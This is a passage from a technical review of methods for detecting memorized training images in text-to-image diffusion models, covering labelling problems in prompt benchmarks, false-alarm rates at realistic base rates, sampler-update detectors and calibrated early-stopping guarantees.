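| Above 0.7 against the paired image in 20 seeds | 135 of 446 | 30% |

On the verified matching copies and templates, every score that subtracts a baseline reached an AUC of 1.000, as did the row-sum score. But the 181 prompts with no verified copy also scored high. At a 1% false positive rate, the squared score difference between predictions with and without the prompt flagged 376 of the 400 prompts. Only 219 of the 400 have a verified copy, so it flagged at least 157 of the other 181, or 87%.

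The detector's record is almost perfect if these 181 prompts are left out. If they are counted as ordinary prompts, along with the 400 already in the test, the same threshold wrongly flags at least 161 of the 581, or 28%.

Some of the 181 prompts probably do produce copies. Webster gave all but 155 prompts a copy label, so at least 26 of the 181 have one. Generating from four seeds can miss a copy that appears only occasionally, and Di and colleagues found that a prompt often reproduces a training image other than the one paired with it.

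Others may be false alarms from Webster's search. He screened captions by the model's one-step response, so the list may include some that passed the screen but never led to a copy. A detector that also measures the strength of the response would flag them anyway. Generating a few hundred images from each of these prompts and searching the whole training set for matches would help separate the two cases.

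### Different rules for Stable Diffusion 2

The labels also explain why researchers disagree about whether Stable Diffusion 2 has usable memorized prompts. Webster's list for that model has 500 prompts too, but he labelled only 4 as matching copies and 215 as templates, and identified no copy for the other 281. The list therefore has 219 usable prompts for researchers who accept templates, but only 4 for those who study exact copies.

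Studies that use the 219 prompts leave out those for which Webster found no copy, but on v1.4 they usually keep such prompts and count them as memorized. The test set for version 2 is therefore labeled more accurately. Of the 174 prompts that Mahajan and colleagues tested on v2.1, 145 (83%) gave a verified template copy, compared with 55% on v1.4. This difference alone can make a detector score higher on v2.1.

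Most of the prompts for version 2 also begin with "Shaw Floors", so a high score may mostly reflect one family of flooring pictures. Mahajan and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.989 to 1.000 for the best AUC on v2.1. They computed it by resampling individual prompts, which treats near-identical prompts as independent evidence and makes the interval too narrow.

### Unchecked ordinary prompts

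Wen and colleagues assume that none of their 2,000 ordinary prompts is memorized, but 500 of them are LAION captions. Somepalli and colleagues found at least a partial match for 1.88% of such captions, which would be about nine of the 500. A 1% false positive rate means only 20 false alarms among the 2,000 prompts, so some of the alarms counted as false may be correct.

Other choices make the test easier. Another quarter of the prompts are random strings, which are unlikely to resemble a memorized caption. The prompts that Ren and colleagues had ChatGPT write also differ in style from many memorized captions. A harder test would use captions of heavily duplicated training images that the model does not copy. Many of these would look like memorized captions, so a detector could not succeed by recognizing style.

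The choice of ordinary prompts may partly explain why published results differ so much. With one image and one step, at a 1% false positive rate, the magnitude metric caught 76.0% of the 500 memorized prompts in Wen and colleagues' test and 89.6% in Jeon and colleagues' test. Wen and colleagues used 2,000 ordinary prompts, and Jeon and colleagues used 500.

Running the same code does not guarantee the same result. Kim and Lee reported an AUC of 0.997 on v1.4 for curvature minus the curvature without a prompt. Mahajan and colleagues ran the official code and got 0.969, although their figures for v2.1 closely matched the published ones. For curvature without that subtraction, they got a true positive rate of 0.547, much higher than Kim and Lee's 0.082. Mahajan and colleagues do not explain these differences.

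Mahajan and colleagues' test used 400 ordinary prompts, so a 1% false positive rate means four false alarms. A few unusual prompts, such as requests for plain backgrounds, can therefore move the threshold and change the true positive rate considerably. Four false alarms in 400 are also compatible with an actual false positive rate of about 0.3% to 2.5%.

### When memorized prompts are rare

In these tests, between a fifth and half of the prompts count as memorized. In ordinary use the share is probably far smaller, so false alarms matter more. Write $\pi$ for the share of prompts that are memorized. The share of alarms that are correct is

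$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

Wen and colleagues reached a true positive rate of 0.944 at a 1% false positive rate, using one image and ten steps. The table applies these rates to a million prompts.

| Share of prompts memorized | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.88% | 17,747 | 9,812 | 64% |
| 1 in 3,700 | about 255 | 9,997 | 2.5% |
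| 1 in 10,000 | 94 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The first row uses Somepalli and colleagues' figure, which includes partial and loose matches. The second uses *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, in which Carlini and colleagues confirmed 94 near-exact copies among images generated from the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images. Captions from the rest of the training set should produce such copies less often, so 1 in 10,000 is a reasonable guess for ordinary captions. The share of memorized prompts among those that people type is unknown. Someone trying to extract training images would submit far more memorized prompts than other users do.

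If 1 in 10,000 prompts is memorized, the detector raises about 106 false alarms for each correct one. For half of its alarms to be correct, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0094%, or one ordinary prompt in 10,600. A test with 2,000 ordinary prompts is too small to confirm a rate that low. Even if it produced no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 0.15%, which would make only about 6% of alarms correct. Confirming the required rate would take roughly 32,000 ordinary prompts without a false alarm.

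This makes the detector unsuitable for blocking prompts automatically, but it could serve as a filter. It flags about 10,100 images per million, and a service could compare only those with its training images. That would cut comparisons by 99% and miss about 6 of the 100 memorized prompts. Webster's search for memorized prompts worked similarly.

### How the scores transfer to other models

Mahajan and colleagues compared six scores on four models, including Stable Diffusion v1.4 and v2.1. A third model, Realistic Vision, is a fine-tuned version of v1.5 and retains many of its memorized images, so testing it on Webster's prompts for version 1 is only partly a new test.

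The fourth is the promptless face model they trained with planted watermarks. It uses a transformer instead of a U-Net and was trained by flow matching, in which the network learns to predict the difference between the noise and the clean image, not the noise alone. They also repeated 20 of the photographs 100 times each to plant whole-image copies. The table gives true positive rates at a 1% false positive rate.

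| Score | v1.4 | v2.1 | Realistic Vision | Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curvature alone | 0.547 | 0.040 | 0.018 | 0.308 |
| Curvature minus curvature without a prompt | 0.915 | 0.966 | 0.865 | – |
| Curvature minus curvature in an earlier version | 0.897 | 0.954 | 0.825 | 0.363 |
| Squared score difference, with and without the prompt | 0.940 | 0.966 | 0.935 | – |
| Squared score difference from an earlier version | 0.925 | 0.971 | 0.790 | 0.500 |
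| Row sums | 0.873 | 0.971 | 0.640 | 0.483 |

Curvature alone detects more than half of the listed prompts on v1.4 but almost none on v2.1 or Realistic Vision. The scores that compare predictions with and without the prompt are the most reliable across the three text-to-image models, but they cannot be computed for the transformer, which takes no prompt.

On the transformer, no score detects more than half of the copies. Every score separates whole-image copies perfectly from ordinary samples, so the misses are among the watermarked pictures, where the watermark covers about 4% of the image. The row-sum detector summarizes its map by the 90th percentile, which such a small region can barely change. Within a watermarked picture, the same map separates the watermark from its surroundings almost perfectly from step 20 onward, so the network's response contains the information but the summary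 score loses most of it. A score designed for small regions might do much better.

The squared score difference gave the best result on the transformer, but it needs an earlier version of the model as its baseline, and outsiders rarely get to choose one. Its AUC was 0.839 with a version saved after 2.5% of training and 0.943 with one saved after 75%. Row sums reached an AUC of 0.902 without a baseline. The test included only 241 ordinary samples, so the true positive rates in the last column depend on about two false alarms.

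A fixed threshold can fail even when the detector ranks its tuning images almost perfectly. On v1.4, the threshold that Mahajan and colleagues tuned for their row-sum check classified every template, 92.5% of whole-image copies and 2.2% of ordinary images as memorized. On Realistic Vision, it missed over a quarter of whole-image copies and misclassified 5.1% of ordinary images as memorized, although the AUC on the tuning images had been 0.999. The tuning set contained only 28 whole-image copies. Published true positive rates at 1% FPR don't show this problem, because researchers set the threshold on the same ordinary prompts they use to report the result.

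The transformer experiment cannot show whether signals from the prompt carry over to newer text-to-image models. Kim and colleagues limit their account of guidance to diffusion models and leave flow-based ones to future work. A proper test would need prompts that a newer model itself has memorized.

### Unstable updates in Broken Memories

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Memories*, detect memorization from the size of the changes a sampler makes to the latent. They noticed that memorized prompts often produced visibly damaged images with PNDM, the default sampler of Stable Diffusion v1. With DDIM, the deterministic sampler used in most other studies, the images could look normal, but the latents still behaved unusually.

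PNDM combines the current noise prediction with the three before it. The standard fourth-order formula for this, with $f_0$ for the current prediction and $f_1$ to $f_3$ for the earlier ones, is

$$\frac{55f_0 - 59f_1 + 37f_2 - 9f_3}{24}$$

The weights add up to 1, so when the four predictions agree, combining them gives the same prediction. But the absolute values of the weights add up to 6.7, so predictions that swing back and forth between steps can produce much larger updates. This would explain why the damage is visible with PNDM but not always with DDIM, which uses only the current prediction.

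To build the detector, Huang and colleagues run a small set of ordinary prompts, for example 50, and record the length of the latent's change $\delta_t$ at each step. From its mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$, they define a normal range:

$$\big[\mu_t - \gamma\sigma_t,\ \mu_t + \gamma\sigma_t\big]$$

with $\gamma = 3$, for instance. A run that leaves this range shows signs of memorization. The sampler can then limit the size of the latent and its updates and carry on, instead of starting again with a new prompt. Huang and colleagues report an AUC above 0.999 on v1.4 and no memorized images after this correction, at a cost of about 0.01 seconds per image.

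The range, which they call an "empirical stability region", describes how large updates usually are, not whether the sampler is numerically stable. Testing stability directly would require the eigenvalues of the network's Jacobian, which they consider too computationally demanding to calculate. Their proof that ordinary runs stay inside the range assumes that updates are rarely far from their average.

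Their explanation for memorized prompts relies on the less plausible assumption that the noise prediction with the prompt is much longer than the one without it. Early in a run, both predictions estimate the noise in a latent with 16,384 entries, so both should be about 128 long. The difference between them can still be unusually large because they point in different directions, and guidance amplifies that difference.

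Suppose that the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt has a length of 8 for a memorized prompt and 2 for an ordinary one, and is at right angles to the prediction without the prompt. At a guidance strength of 7.5, the guided prediction has a length of 141 for the memorized prompt and 129 for the ordinary one. At a strength of 1, both lengths are almost exactly 128. In this example, the detector would lose its signal when guidance is weak, but the magnitude metric would still be four times as large for the memorized prompt. Zhao and colleagues found that memorized prompts often produce images close to the training image even at a strength of 1, so the detector should be tested at that strength.

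The normal range also depends on the sampler, the number of steps and the guidance strength, so changing any of them requires new calibration runs. Checking every step also creates many chances for a false alarm. If the lengths followed a normal distribution, an ordinary run would fall outside a three-standard-deviation range 0.27% of the time at any one step. Over 50 steps, raising an alarm at the first such event could flag up to 13% of ordinary runs.

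### Guaranteed false-alarm rates

*Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Jing, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of repeated checks in a model that generates CIFAR-10 images in 18 steps without prompts. At each step, a small recurrent network uses the measurements made so far to estimate the probability that the run will end in a copy. The team tested it with the trace of the diffusion model's Jacobian, which is related to curvature, and with a measure of how "spiky" the model's internal activations are, which is the standard deviation of the channels' highest activations.

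The guarantee comes from comparing a new run with 383 earlier runs that did not end in copies. The program records each earlier run's highest score over all 18 steps and sets the alarm threshold at the 365th smallest of these scores. If the new run also does not end in a copy and comes from the same source, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 384 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top 19 places, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 19/384, or 4.9%.

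The threshold covers the whole run, because the score crosses it at some step exactly when the run's highest score does. The usual alternative, a Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% allowance equally among the 18 steps. With 383 earlier runs, each step's threshold then has to be the highest score any run reached at that step. This is stricter than necessary because scores at neighbouring steps tend to rise together.

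| Measurement | Calibration | False positive rate | True positive rate | Average noise level at decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jacobian trace | Each step separately | 0.021 | 0.994 | 5.33 |
| Jacobian trace | Highest score in the run | 0.044 | 0.998 | 5.41 |
| Spikiness | Each step separately | 0.017 | 0.994 | 4.90 |
| Spikiness | Highest score in the run | 0.050 | 0.996 | 7.68 |

A higher noise level means an earlier decision. Step 8 has a noise level of 5.32. Using the highest score in the run allowed earlier alarms, especially with spikiness, and caught slightly more copies.

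The guarantee on false alarms does not require the scores to follow any particular distribution, but it does not ensure that the detector will catch copies. It also requires new runs to come from the same source as the calibration runs. A text-to-image service that calibrated on LAION captions would lose the guarantee if its users wrote different kinds of prompts.

The near-perfect true positive rates come from an easy version of the task. Jing and colleagues count a run as a copy if its SSCD score is above 0.9 and as ordinary if it is below 0.5, and they exclude everything in between. Partial and imperfect copies can fall in that excluded range, so those rates don't apply to them.

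Guaranteeing a lower false-alarm rate requires more calibration runs. A method that uses the highest score needs at least 19 runs to guarantee a rate of 5%, and at least 9,999 to guarantee 1 in 10,000. Correcting separately for each of 18 steps would raise the second number to 179,999. With 50 ordinary runs, as in the example from *Broken Memories*, the highest-score method could not guarantee a rate below about 2%.

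### Detection from an image or an unusual embedding

The detectors above take measurements while a model generates an image, so they cannot directly determine whether it has memorized an image whose caption is unknown, which is the question Jiang and colleagues raise.

Ross and colleagues' intrinsic-dimension estimate needs only an image, but simple images that the model did not copy can also score low. Measuring row sums without a prompt might miss many memorized images, because Stable Diffusion responds less sharply to them when it receives no prompt.

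The embedding search by Kowalczuk and colleagues offers a more direct test, because it reproduces memorized images in far fewer steps than ordinary photographs. An image's owner would not need to know its caption, since searches from random embeddings also worked for the one memorized image the team tried. However, the team used only 100 ordinary photographs, too few to show that the false positive rate is below 1%. The number of steps may also depend on how simple or typical a picture is.

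Researchers calibrated the prompt detectors on ordinary captions, so the detectors may also be less reliable on embeddings found by such a search. One sign of this is that after several rounds of pruning, the test in NeMo sometimes found no memorization even though a new embedding still produced the copy.

Of the other signals, the magnitude metric should remain high, because an embedding that gives the same image from every seed must strongly influence the early noise predictions. It might also give false alarms on embeddings that force the model to draw an ordinary photograph. Attention entropy is harder to predict. With ordinary captions, the beginning token carries no information about the prompt, but a free search could put information there, which would change what high attention on that token means. Row sums measure how firmly the model fixes the picture, so they may depend less on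 how the embedding looks. These predictions still need to be tested on the embeddings themselves.

The risk to a commercial service is smaller than it seems, because users can normally type only words, and anyone who can insert arbitrary embeddings probably controls the model and can switch the detector off. Unusual written prompts matter more, but the ones Hong and colleagues found are not a fair test of the magnitude metric, because they used that metric to guide their search.

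### What a sound evaluation would contain

A better test would label images instead of prompts, as Chen and colleagues did. For each image, the label should record the best match in the whole training set, whether the match is full or partial, and where it lies. Borderline cases should stay in the results as a separate group.

Some of the memorized prompts should come from a search that uses no internal signal, such as generating images from a random sample of training captions and comparing them with the training set. This would take far more computation than Webster's method, but it would reveal copies that produce weak signals. Researchers could also add cases with known answers by training models on planted duplicates, if they vary the size of the copied region and the number of repetitions.

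The ordinary prompts should include captions of duplicated images that the model does not copy, requests for plain backgrounds, and prompts from real users. The test needs tens of thousands of these prompts to measure performance at a memorization rate of 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a set of 32,000 would contain about three memorized prompts, so researchers should check every flagged output against the training data before counting it as a false alarm.

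Researchers should keep prompts that share a template together when they divide the data, so that they don't tune a detector on one flooring picture and test it on another. They should fix the threshold before the test and apply it unchanged to other samplers, guidance strengths and models. They should also report the number of false alarms per correct alarm at several plausible memorization rates, with separate figures for full copies, templates and small regions such as watermarks.
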